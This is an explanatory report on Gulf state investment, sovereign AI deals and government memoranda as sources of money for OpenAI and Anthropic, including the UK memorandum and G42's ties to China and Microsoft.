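# Foreign government deals and Gulf investment as funding for frontier AI labs

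## What kinds of money do foreign governments bring to AI companies?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are the American firms OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2023, such labs have turned to foreign governments for business and capital. Governments buy access to the models, offer sites and power for data centres, and invest in the labs through state-owned funds. The largest of these partners are the oil and gas monarchies of the Persian Gulf, above all Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

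### Why the labs need outside capital

A lab pays for computing long before customers pay for the results. It needs chips to train a new model, and then more chips for inference, or running the trained model to answer requests. According to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the company's plans, and it took a $5 billion charge because it had to buy hardware at a premium. A lab that wants cheaper capacity therefore has to commit large sums based on a guess about demand a year or more away.

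Anthropic's finances are the easier of the two to see, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the filing that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic's sales therefore nearly cover its operating expenses, but they cannot cover the roughly $895.4 billion it has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

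Sales are growing far too quickly for 13 years to be a forecast, but the figure gives an idea of the size of the bet. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported in September that Anthropic largely could not cancel its computing commitments, which then stood at $518 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. On his account, past losses explain little of Anthropic's need for capital, because it is holding the money to pay future bills.

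OpenAI also needs capital for the future, and it has large losses to cover now. It is privately held, and its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors, so they are a little less reliable. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion, apparently excluding share pay. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its computing commitments through 2030 are an estimated $750 billion, and it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet,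 according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). In a July presentation, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, more than twice that balance.

Anthropic can raise outside money more easily than OpenAI. It received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and another $26 billion from a private sale alongside it. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion private round, after cutting the target from $30 billion and giving investors more time. OpenAI also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. An investor that can quickly commit several billion dollars is therefore valuable to OpenAI, and Gulf states own some of the funds that can do this.

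### Sales, data centres and shares

Revenue is what a company earns by supplying goods or services to its customers. A lab earns revenue from a foreign government when the government buys something from it, such as subscriptions for civil servants, model access for a ministry's software, or a national licence that covers all of a country's students or citizens. If the government pays in advance, the lab has the cash at once but records the revenue only as it delivers the service.

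In infrastructure deals, the host state, or a company it controls, pays for some or all of a data centre (land, power supply, buildings, chips), and the lab uses part of the capacity. The lab need not receive any of the construction money. Usually the lab, or a cloud company acting for it, pays the owner for the computing it uses, so the data centre appears as a cost in the lab's accounts. The best-known example is Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that extends Stargate, the data centre programme that OpenAI and its partners began in the United States in January 2025.

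A government can also buy shares, usually through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. If the lab issues new shares, it receives cash in exchange for part ownership of the company and owes no service in return. Accountants record the sum as shareholders' equity rather than revenue.

Only sales are revenue, though people often use the word for all three. A host state's data centre is probably an expense for the lab, which will pay rent on it. Counting a share purchase as revenue makes it look likely to recur next year, but the fund may never invest again. Sales figures can also mislead. OpenAI's "annualised revenue" of about $50 billion in November 2026 is extrapolated from current subscriptions and usage; the company expects revenue of about $35 billion for the full year.

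### What $1 billion buys

Suppose a state spends $1 billion on a five-year national licence, paid in advance. The lab receives $1 billion in cash, records $200 million of revenue a year, and has to serve the users. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share pay and charitable gifts, was 15% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, about $150 million of the $1 billion would be profit. OpenAI's costs in the same quarter were about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, though much of that presumably went on research and training, which one more contract would hardly increase.

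The state receives five years of access and owns nothing at the end, though it can decline to renew. If it had agreed to pay year by year, it might be able to stop sooner, depending on the contract. The lab controls the model and can end the service if the terms allow, which is a risk for a government that has built its schools or its tax office around a foreign model. Sovereign AI deals, in which a lab helps a state obtain AI services or computing capacity that the state regards as its own, are attractive partly because they seem to offer some protection against this.

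Now let a company that the state owns spend the $1 billion on a data centre and rent it to the lab. The lab receives no cash. It gets the use of computing capacity without having to raise the billion itself, and it gets it on long-term terms, which matters when short-term capacity, in the words of Anthropic's filing, "currently costs significantly more". The owner will want its money back. If it asks for repayment over five years with a return of 10% a year, the rent works out at

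$$\$1\text{ billion} \times \frac{0.10}{1 - 1.10^{-5}} \approx \$264 \text{ million a year},$$

before electricity and staff. Over the five years about $1.3 billion flows from the lab to the state. The terms here are invented, and a real host might accept a lower return or supply cheap power in order to attract a famous tenant. In that case the lab's gain is the discount, which could be well worth having but is a great deal smaller than the headline price of the building.

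The state receives rent, a building full of chips, and computing on its own soil and under its own law. It can refuse to build the next phase, or rent the space to someone else when the lease ends. In a serious dispute, it could cut the power or seize the site. The lab can leave when its lease allows, but it would then need capacity elsewhere, perhaps at the premium that Anthropic paid in 2026. The US government can also block the next shipment of advanced American AI chips by refusing an export licence, its permission to send controlled goods to a foreign buyer.

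Finally, the state can buy shares. Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, $1 billion buys about 12 million shares, or 0.067% of the company. If the shares are new, the lab keeps the whole sum, minus fees, and owes no interest or repayment. A purchase from an existing shareholder may also be described as an investment in Anthropic, but the lab gets none of that money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering.

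In return, the state gets a claim on the company's future value and perhaps some votes. Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, generally carry none. The state cannot ask the lab for its money back, but it can sell the shares to somebody else. A large sale might lower the share price, but it would not take cash from the lab. The lab also cannot easily remove a shareholder it no longer wants.

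The state can withhold its next investment, and the size of its stake is a poor guide to how much influence this gives it. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December 2026, $1 billion would buy 0.08% of the company, but it would also fill 5% of the $20 billion round that OpenAI was struggling to close. A shareholder with 0.08% has almost no say in a vote, yet managers who are short of the last 5% of a round may listen closely to that investor. Such influence without a legal right is soft power, and it is strongest when a lab needs money soon and has few other sources. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September and has since listed successfully, so it is currently much less exposed to this influence than OpenAI.

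### The Gulf funds and companies

Abu Dhabi's main investor in AI is MGX. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, who also rules Abu Dhabi. MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and has invested in chips and data centres. In June 2026 it closed a fund of nearly $50 billion, roughly the amount of cash OpenAI expects to burn in a year. Much of the money came from outside the emirate. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) lists regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and other large institutions among the contributors. The source of the money may not matter much for questions of influence, since Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX regardless of who contributes. MGX aims to have more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX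 scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

MGX's founding partners are Mubadala and G42. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund of about $385 billion, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, that invests in many industries besides AI. G42 is an AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, and it leads the construction of Stargate UAE. The same official therefore has influence over both MGX, a shareholder in the American labs, and the company that builds data centre capacity for one of them.

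Qatar and Saudi Arabia each have a large fund of their own. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which holds shares in Anthropic, belongs to the Qatari state, and the emir appoints its board. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The fund owns Humain, which it launched in 2025 to build data centres and AI products in the kingdom. Voters cannot remove the government in any of the three countries, and a small circle around each ruler decides on very large investments.

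### What the labs say they are for

Both labs claim a purpose beyond profit. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This report calls such a purpose a "safety mission" where it may conflict with profit.

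Neither mission rules out foreign state money. A lab can argue that it needs capital to stay at the frontier, and that it can do little for the safety of advanced AI unless it is there. But the same companies describe their product as dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If they are right, it matters who has influence over the technology, and this raises two worries about foreign governments.

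Money from foreign governments raises two worries. The first is influence over decisions. A government that owns shares, buys licences or may fund the next round could sway what a lab builds, whom it serves or how its models treat politically awkward subjects. It might do so without making a demand, if executives start to guess what would please it. The second is loss of control over the technology. A data centre abroad puts advanced chips, and sometimes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), within reach of a foreign state. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the lab's permission. Share purchases mainly raise the first worry. Data centres raise both, because a host that can switch off capacity that a lab's customers depend on can pressure the lab even if it never touches a chip.

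## What do OpenAI for Countries and the national memoranda commit each side to?

OpenAI makes most of its sovereign AI deals through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it launched in May 2025 as an extension of Stargate. It was still adding countries in November 2026. Many of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, signed statements of intent that usually have no legal force. A memorandum can lead to a contract, but several of the best-known ones have so far led to very little.

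### The offer of May 2025

*Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025) said that many governments had asked for their own Stargates, and listed what a partnership would include. The main item was help building data centres on a country's own soil, so that its data could stay there and new industries could grow around the site. OpenAI did not offer to pay for the data centres, and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that participating countries were expected to help fund them.

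OpenAI would also provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in healthcare, education and public services. OpenAI did not specify who would pay for this or how far it would change the model to suit a government.

The item on security was vaguer. OpenAI promised to "continue evolving" the controls on its models, including the physical security of data centres. This describes what OpenAI meant to do anyway and sets no standard against which a partner could check its work. OpenAI added a separate paper on security ten days later.

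Under the last two items, OpenAI and the partner country would together raise a national fund for start-ups, of unstated size, and the country would invest in "expanding the global Stargate Project". OpenAI was therefore partly asking countries to finance its own building programme. It did not specify whether they would do this by lending, buying shares or owning part of a data centre. The UAE agreed to such an investment in the United States as part of the Stargate UAE deal later that month. Most other countries could not realistically do the same, because few governments have as much spare capital as Abu Dhabi.

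OpenAI would do all of this "in coordination with the US government". It had little choice, because Washington can refuse export licences for the chips. The US government has since begun promoting these deals too. OpenAI signed a memorandum with Chile in November 2026 with support from a Commerce Department programme that helps American AI companies sell abroad. In *Introducing OpenAI for Chile*, OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of that programme.

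OpenAI's first goal was ten projects with individual countries or regions. By January 2026, eleven countries had signed up, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. If each country counts as a project, OpenAI passed its target within nine months. But the deals differed widely. Estonia was putting ChatGPT into its secondary schools, while the UAE was getting a data centre campus with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Estonia had announced its schools agreement in February 2025, before the programme existed.

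OpenAI for Countries had moved away from data centres by January 2026. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the programme in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) described the job as working with governments on AI infrastructure. But a month later, Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) argued that the main problem was that countries used AI too little. On OpenAI's figures, the typical heavy user used about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as the typical user. Osborne's new offerings were in education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups, which cost OpenAI much less to supply than a data centre and create customers for it.

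### What OpenAI means by democratic AI

OpenAI said it started the programme to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI that protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles". Its three examples, which did not include elections, were that people should be free to choose how they work with and direct AI, that governments should not use AI to amass control, and that companies should compete in a free market.

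A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper addressed partly to European policymakers, gave the term a more geopolitical meaning. It contrasted democratic AI with China's "autocratic version of AI" and called for AI around the world to be built on American rather than Chinese technology. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between the two. Axios added that there was plenty of disagreement, in the United States and elsewhere, about what democratic AI meant.

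The first partner, the UAE, was an awkward one for this argument. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the deal as the first under a programme "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Hereditary rulers govern the UAE, and it has no political parties. Unlike voters in monarchies such as Norway and Britain, Emirati voters cannot remove the people who decide how the state uses AI. This matters because OpenAI's second example was that governments should not use AI to amass control. The same problem comes up with some later partners, such as Jordan and Kazakhstan, which were both in the first group of countries to join OpenAI's education programme.

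OpenAI could answer that "democratic AI" describes the product, not the customer. People in an unelected state may learn more from an American chatbot than from a Chinese one, and a refusal might have sent Abu Dhabi to Chinese suppliers. This is a serious argument, but it does not address the second example, because a ministry could still use OpenAI's models to watch the same citizens its chatbot answers freely. Preventing that would take contract terms and a way to enforce them, and OpenAI's May 2025 offer contained neither. The list of partners makes most sense if "democratic AI" means AI that an American company supplies with the US government's approval. OpenAI may have good reasons for wanting that, but it is a weaker claim than the words suggest.

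### What it has signed since

The agreements fall into three main types: data centre projects, licences that give pupils or citizens access to ChatGPT, and statements of intent. Some countries have more than one type.

| Country | Agreement | Date | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Data centre | July 2025 | Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026, and OpenAI plans to use some through Microsoft |
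| United Kingdom | Statement of intent, then data centre | July and September 2025 | OpenAI paused the data centre in April 2026 |
| South Korea | Statement of intent, with data centre plans | October 2025 | Talks on a flood-warning system in January 2026 |
| Argentina | Letter of intent for a data centre | October 2025 | Still a letter of intent in October 2026 |
| India | Data centre capacity from the Tata group | February 2026 | First 100 megawatts planned |
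| Germany | AI services for public bodies, with SAP | September 2025 | Launch planned for 2026 |
| Estonia | School licence | February 2025 | In use in secondary schools |
| Greece | School access | September 2025 | Joined OpenAI's education programme in January 2026 |
| Malta | National access | May 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus agreed for citizens |
| Chile | Statement of intent | November 2026 | Joint team to draw up a work plan |

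Data centre projects have fared worst. They usually begin with an announcement or a letter of intent. A customer then signs an offtake agreement, a binding promise to rent capacity, which the developer can show to lenders to finance the building. If the customer doesn't sign, the developer has to find another tenant or build at its own risk. OpenAI's projects in Norway, Britain and Argentina all ran into trouble at the offtake stage.

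Norway's was the most ambitious of the three. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a planned campus near the Arctic town of Narvik with 230 megawatts (MW) of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British cloud company, would design and build the campus and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI would be an early customer, or "initial offtaker". OpenAI counted the project under OpenAI for Countries, but the agreement was among companies. The Norwegian state was not a partner, and OpenAI proposed only to talk to officials about further collaboration.

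OpenAI had wanted about half of the site, but it and Nscale failed to agree terms, and in April 2026 Microsoft took the capacity instead (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get its computing there through Microsoft, with which it already had a $250 billion cloud contract. Microsoft's new order was for 30,000 chips, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

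Construction has continued without OpenAI as the direct tenant. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported in September that the builder Hent now had contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW, due for completion in 2027. The capacity is less than half of the original 230 MW, and the completion date is later than planned. Norway has lost little because a richer tenant stepped in. OpenAI may not have lost much either, but it gave up the direct relationship with the site that was supposed to make the project a Stargate.

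In Argentina, nobody has stepped in to pay for the planned data centre. President Javier Milei's government announced the $25 billion project in Patagonia in October 2025 and described it as a joint venture with OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy. But OpenAI did not plan to spend "a single peso", according to *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025). The planned size was 500 MW, with construction starting in 2026 and the first 100 MW running by the end of 2027 (La Nación, 2025).

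The two companies described their letter of intent differently. Emiliano Kargieman, a co-founder of Sur Energy, said that investment funds would pay for the site and that OpenAI had committed to buying the computing. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* described a letter "to explore" a project. The difference matters because a lender can rely on a commitment to buy, but not on one to explore. A later article in the Buenos Aires Times reported that Sur Energy had posted nothing on LinkedIn for more than six months. In October 2026, an Argentine news site marked the letter's anniversary with a headline that translates as "a year of letter of intent" (AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026)).

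Reports of these deals often overstate the role of governments. La Nación listed Germany and Norway among the governments that had signed agreements similar to Argentina's, but the German deal is with SAP, a German software company, which plans to offer OpenAI's models to public bodies from servers in Germany. The Indian deal is also with a company, the Tata group, whose new data centre business took OpenAI as its first customer. The project's first phase is 100 MW, with an option to grow to one gigawatt. South Korea's government did sign a memorandum, alongside data centre plans that OpenAI made with Samsung and SK, two Korean conglomerates. RTÉ reported that by January 2026 OpenAI was also exploring a deal with the country's water authority for a system to warn of floods and other water disasters.

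School and national licences have progressed further, perhaps because they need no construction. Estonia's secondary schools use ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education. Greece first ran a pilot in secondary schools, and in January 2026 it joined Estonia, the UAE, Slovakia and others in the first group of OpenAI's Education for Countries programme. Partners get wider access to the tools, and training and certificates for teachers and students. In return, OpenAI gets large-scale research on how AI affects learning and, in Osborne's account, governments' help in improving its models. It also gets students who learned on its product, which may be worth more to it than the fee.

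Malta went furthest, with an agreement in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals. What Malta pays is a separate question from what its citizens pay, but a rough upper limit is easy to work out. Malta has a little over half a million residents. If every one of them had a subscription, and the government paid the usual American price of $20 a month, OpenAI would receive

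$$550{,}000 \times \$20 \times 12 \approx \$132 \text{ million a year}.$$

That is under 0.4% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. The true figure is surely lower, since few governments pay full price and not everyone will sign up. A licence for a small country is therefore useful as publicity and as a model for larger countries, but it does not noticeably help meet OpenAI's cash needs. Only a large country paying close to the normal price would do that.

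Chile's memorandum commits each side to much less. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants, and offer start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and write a first work plan. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides will settle later what each provides. OpenAI said it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". The memorandum also offers mentoring instead of the national start-up fund in the offer of May 2025. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI in the same month, and their subjects included investment, so OpenAI evidently offers different terms to a partner with capital.

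### The UK memorandum, section by section

Britain's agreement with OpenAI is worth reading closely because the government published the full text. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 21 July 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed for the company.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has four sections. The first states the parties' shared beliefs that AI may be the most transformative technology of the age, that Britain should keep a leading AI industry "rooted in democratic values", and that the partnership will support the government's goal of building "sovereign AI in the UK". The parties did not define sovereign AI. OpenAI would keep ownership and control of its models, so "sovereign" can hardly mean that Britain would own the technology.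 It might mean that the computing would take place in Britain, or that Britain would have some say in how the technology develops.

Section 2, on adoption, is the part closest to sales. OpenAI and the department "will collaborate to identify opportunities" to use advanced models throughout government and the private sector. They name justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas, and they may hold workshops to teach AI skills. No ministry has to buy anything, but a supplier that helps a customer decide where to use AI learns what the customer needs before its rivals do, and may shape the specification of a later contract.

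Section 3 covers infrastructure, and OpenAI could meet every obligation in it through discussions alone. OpenAI will work with the department to find "potential routes" to the government's goals for data centres. This "may include exploring" whether OpenAI takes part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. The two sides may also explore building research facilities.

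Section 4, on safety, states that OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to better understand what the models can do and their security risks, and to reduce those risks. This may include a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, as well as joint safety research and work on safeguards. The section does not specify which models the institute may test, whether it gets them before release, or what happens if it finds a serious problem.

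According to its closing lines, the memorandum is voluntary and "not legally binding", so either side can withdraw without paying damages. It does not affect any contracts between the two sides. It also "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means the government can still buy from OpenAI or anyone else under its normal rules.

The announcements sounded firmer than the memorandum. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* states that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute, but the memorandum lists that programme only as something the collaboration "may include". OpenAI's own announcement of the partnership was closer to the memorandum. OpenAI (2025) listed "non-binding commitments to explore", which would be hard to breach.

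### What came of it in Britain

OpenAI was already selling to the British government when it signed the memorandum. Its models powered several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI aids for civil servants. One of these, Consult, used GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to consultations. The government had also built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to help small businesses find official advice. Britain was one of OpenAI's three largest markets for paid subscriptions and for developers who build on its models, so the company had a strong reason to want good relations there.

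In a further deal in October 2025, the Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT to about 2,500 of its staff, in one of the areas that section 2 had named. The memorandum may have helped, though the ministry had run a trial first and might have bought the service anyway. It is hard to trace any contract back to the memorandum because the procurement clause keeps the two legally separate.

The infrastructure side went badly. In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, which was to start with 8,000 chips, mostly in north-east England, and might grow to 31,000. Even 31,000 was less than a third of the number OpenAI had announced for Norway. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI had agreed only to "explore offtake" of the first 8,000, so it had again made no binding promise to rent any.

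OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It told Bloomberg that it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (*OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). "Regulation" referred mainly to the rules on AI and copyright, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Computer Weekly found no planning applications for new data centre capacity and no construction under way at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named.

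British electricity is expensive, but OpenAI's explanation is probably incomplete. Within a week, news broke that it had also failed to sign for capacity in Norway, which energy prices cannot explain because OpenAI had chosen that site partly for its abundant, cheap hydropower. Both decisions fit with OpenAI's efforts to control spending before a planned stock market listing, which Bloomberg mentioned in its report on the British pause. A government that hopes a memorandum will lead to a data centre is therefore relying on the lab's finances as much as on its own energy policy.

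### Agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's was one of three such memoranda in Britain. The same department had signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, and signed another with Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in December 2025. The Anthropic memorandum is similar to OpenAI's, covering the use of Claude in public services, AI for scientific research, and cooperation with the AI Security Institute. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its main website, GOV.UK, starting with help for people looking for work.

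Google DeepMind's promises were more concrete. The company offered British scientists priority access to several of its scientific models and planned to open an automated laboratory for materials research in Britain in 2026. It also agreed on specific research topics with the institute, including how to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The British government would have stronger grounds to complain if Google DeepMind did nothing, because checking whether a laboratory has opened is easier than checking whether two parties have explored something.

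In Britain, all three labs' agreements cover both safety and sales, but Anthropic has sometimes kept the two separate elsewhere. Its October 2025 agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute covered methods of evaluating AI, while its agreement with Iceland the following month covered giving teachers access to Claude. An agreement like Japan's gives a government help with testing without also having to address purchases.

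### Goodwill and access

The combination invites the charge that the company is using a memorandum to win goodwill from people who may later regulate it. In Britain the charge has some force because the department that signed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promotes AI investment, houses the AI Security Institute, and would have a large part in writing any AI law. An official there who wanted strict rules would be opposing a company that the department's minister had just welcomed. When the memorandum was signed, Kyle said that the government's aims for AI "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI". Ministers do say such things in press releases, but it is odd to say this to a company the government may need to restrain.

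The pause of Stargate UK shows how a lab could use this position. By naming regulation as one of its conditions, OpenAI signalled to the government that different rules might bring the investment back. Here the lab has the kind of soft power over a government that a foreign investor can have over a lab. Still, if OpenAI hoped that the memorandum would get it the copyright rules it wanted, it had not succeeded nine months later. The case for bought goodwill rests on the parties' incentives, not on any documented favour. Goodwill might also work by delaying a law or softening a draft, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

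Defenders of the memoranda can reply that the agreements give safety institutes access to models. British law does not require a lab to show its models to the AI Security Institute before release, so the institute depends on the labs' consent. A company that has other business with the government may be more willing to give it. Access is valuable because government testers can use classified knowledge the labs lack to look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

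But the institute had access before the memoranda. It tested a version of Claude and OpenAI's o1 model before their release in late 2024, and section 4 refers to an "existing partnership" with OpenAI. The memorandum could add only the new information-sharing programme, and the parties left even that optional. The government also did not need to discuss sales to get testing. The US government's safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that covered access to models and safety research, and Anthropic's agreement with Japan was similar.

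The reply therefore justifies section 4 much better than the document as a whole. Section 4 is worth having, since a government with no legal right to test a model is better off with a vague promise than with none. But a lab can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes, and an institute that knows this may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Putting sales and investment in the same agreement adds to the pressure, because the department then has more to lose from a quarrel. A separate testing agreement that specified the models, the timing and the right to publish would give the institute more, and the government would lose none of the computing or investment that the memorandum had actually secured.

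## Why did G42 become the American companies' partner in the Gulf?

A foreign company that wants to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi needs land, electricity and official goodwill. G42 can help with all three because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is one of the most powerful people in the state. But in 2023, G42 had close ties to Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted. It agreed to cut those ties under the threat of American trade restrictions, and Microsoft's investment in 2024 made that promise contractually binding.

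### The company and its Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China. Its parent company is his private investment firm, Royal Group, and its other backers include Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42 began in data analysis and surveillance, according to a Bloomberg article that OODA Loop quotes, and then expanded into health care, energy and satellite mapping. It also built Jais, an Arabic language model.

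G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had held senior posts at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cyberintelligence and hacking company. He had also led a firm that helped launch ToTok, an app that American intelligence agencies believed the Emirati government was using to spy on its users.

G42 used hardware from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI. In March 2023, the US Commerce Department put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. G42's 42XFund, launched in 2022 with $10 billion and run from Shanghai, bought stakes in Chinese technology companies, including about $100 million of shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to EnterpriseAM.

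None of this was unusual in the UAE. The telecoms company Etisalat had hired Huawei to build its 5G towers in 2019, and the Washington Institute found that very few officials in the region shared the American worry about spying. For years, the UAE could buy weapons from the United States and networks from China without having to choose between them.

### OpenAI's first deal and the warnings that followed

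OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership on 18 October 2023, a year and a half before OpenAI for Countries. According to G42 (2023), it would build services on OpenAI's models for banks, energy companies, hospitals and public bodies in the UAE and nearby countries. It also promised to prioritise its own infrastructure for OpenAI's inference in the region, which would run in Microsoft's data centres. Mobile World Live noted that the companies did not disclose the price or length of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it brought OpenAI much money. But it did introduce OpenAI to the partner now leading construction of Stargate UAE.

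Less than six weeks later, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had been warning about G42 in classified assessments. The agencies feared that China was using the company to get American technology and data. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised G42's work with Chinese companies directly with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a summary in The Decoder. The assessments remain secret, so the public knows of them only through what officials have told reporters.

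Xiao responded within days, telling the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). When The Wire China asked G42 about its Chinese links, the company replied that it chose partners "with shared values" and had done well on AI governance, which did not deny any specific link.

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He argued that G42 could pass American hardware and software on to its Chinese affiliates. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as the American companies at risk.

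Parts of Gallagher's case were easy to check, such as G42's dealings with Huawei and BGI and Xiao's earlier jobs. His most serious charge, that companies in Xiao's network "materially support" the Chinese military's use of civilian technology, relied on "documents reviewed by the Committee". Many of the listed affiliates were DarkMatter companies in China, connected to G42 partly through shared executives. These connections are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that G42 had passed anything on.

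Gallagher may not have known that G42 had already privately agreed with the Commerce Department's export control bureau in 2023 to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reported the agreement, citing people familiar with the talks. By February 2024 G42 was saying it had sold its Chinese holdings.

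### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

Microsoft announced on 15 April 2024 that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2024). The investment went from an American company to a Gulf one, the reverse of the Gulf funds' later investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that much of the money would return to Microsoft as G42 paid for Azure.

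The stake was also a small part of Microsoft's plans for the UAE. Microsoft (2025) put its total spending there from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including more than $10 billion for data centres and other cloud infrastructure. G42 was therefore valuable to Microsoft mainly as a way into the UAE market, and perhaps into others, since the two companies also planned to work together in countries such as Kenya.

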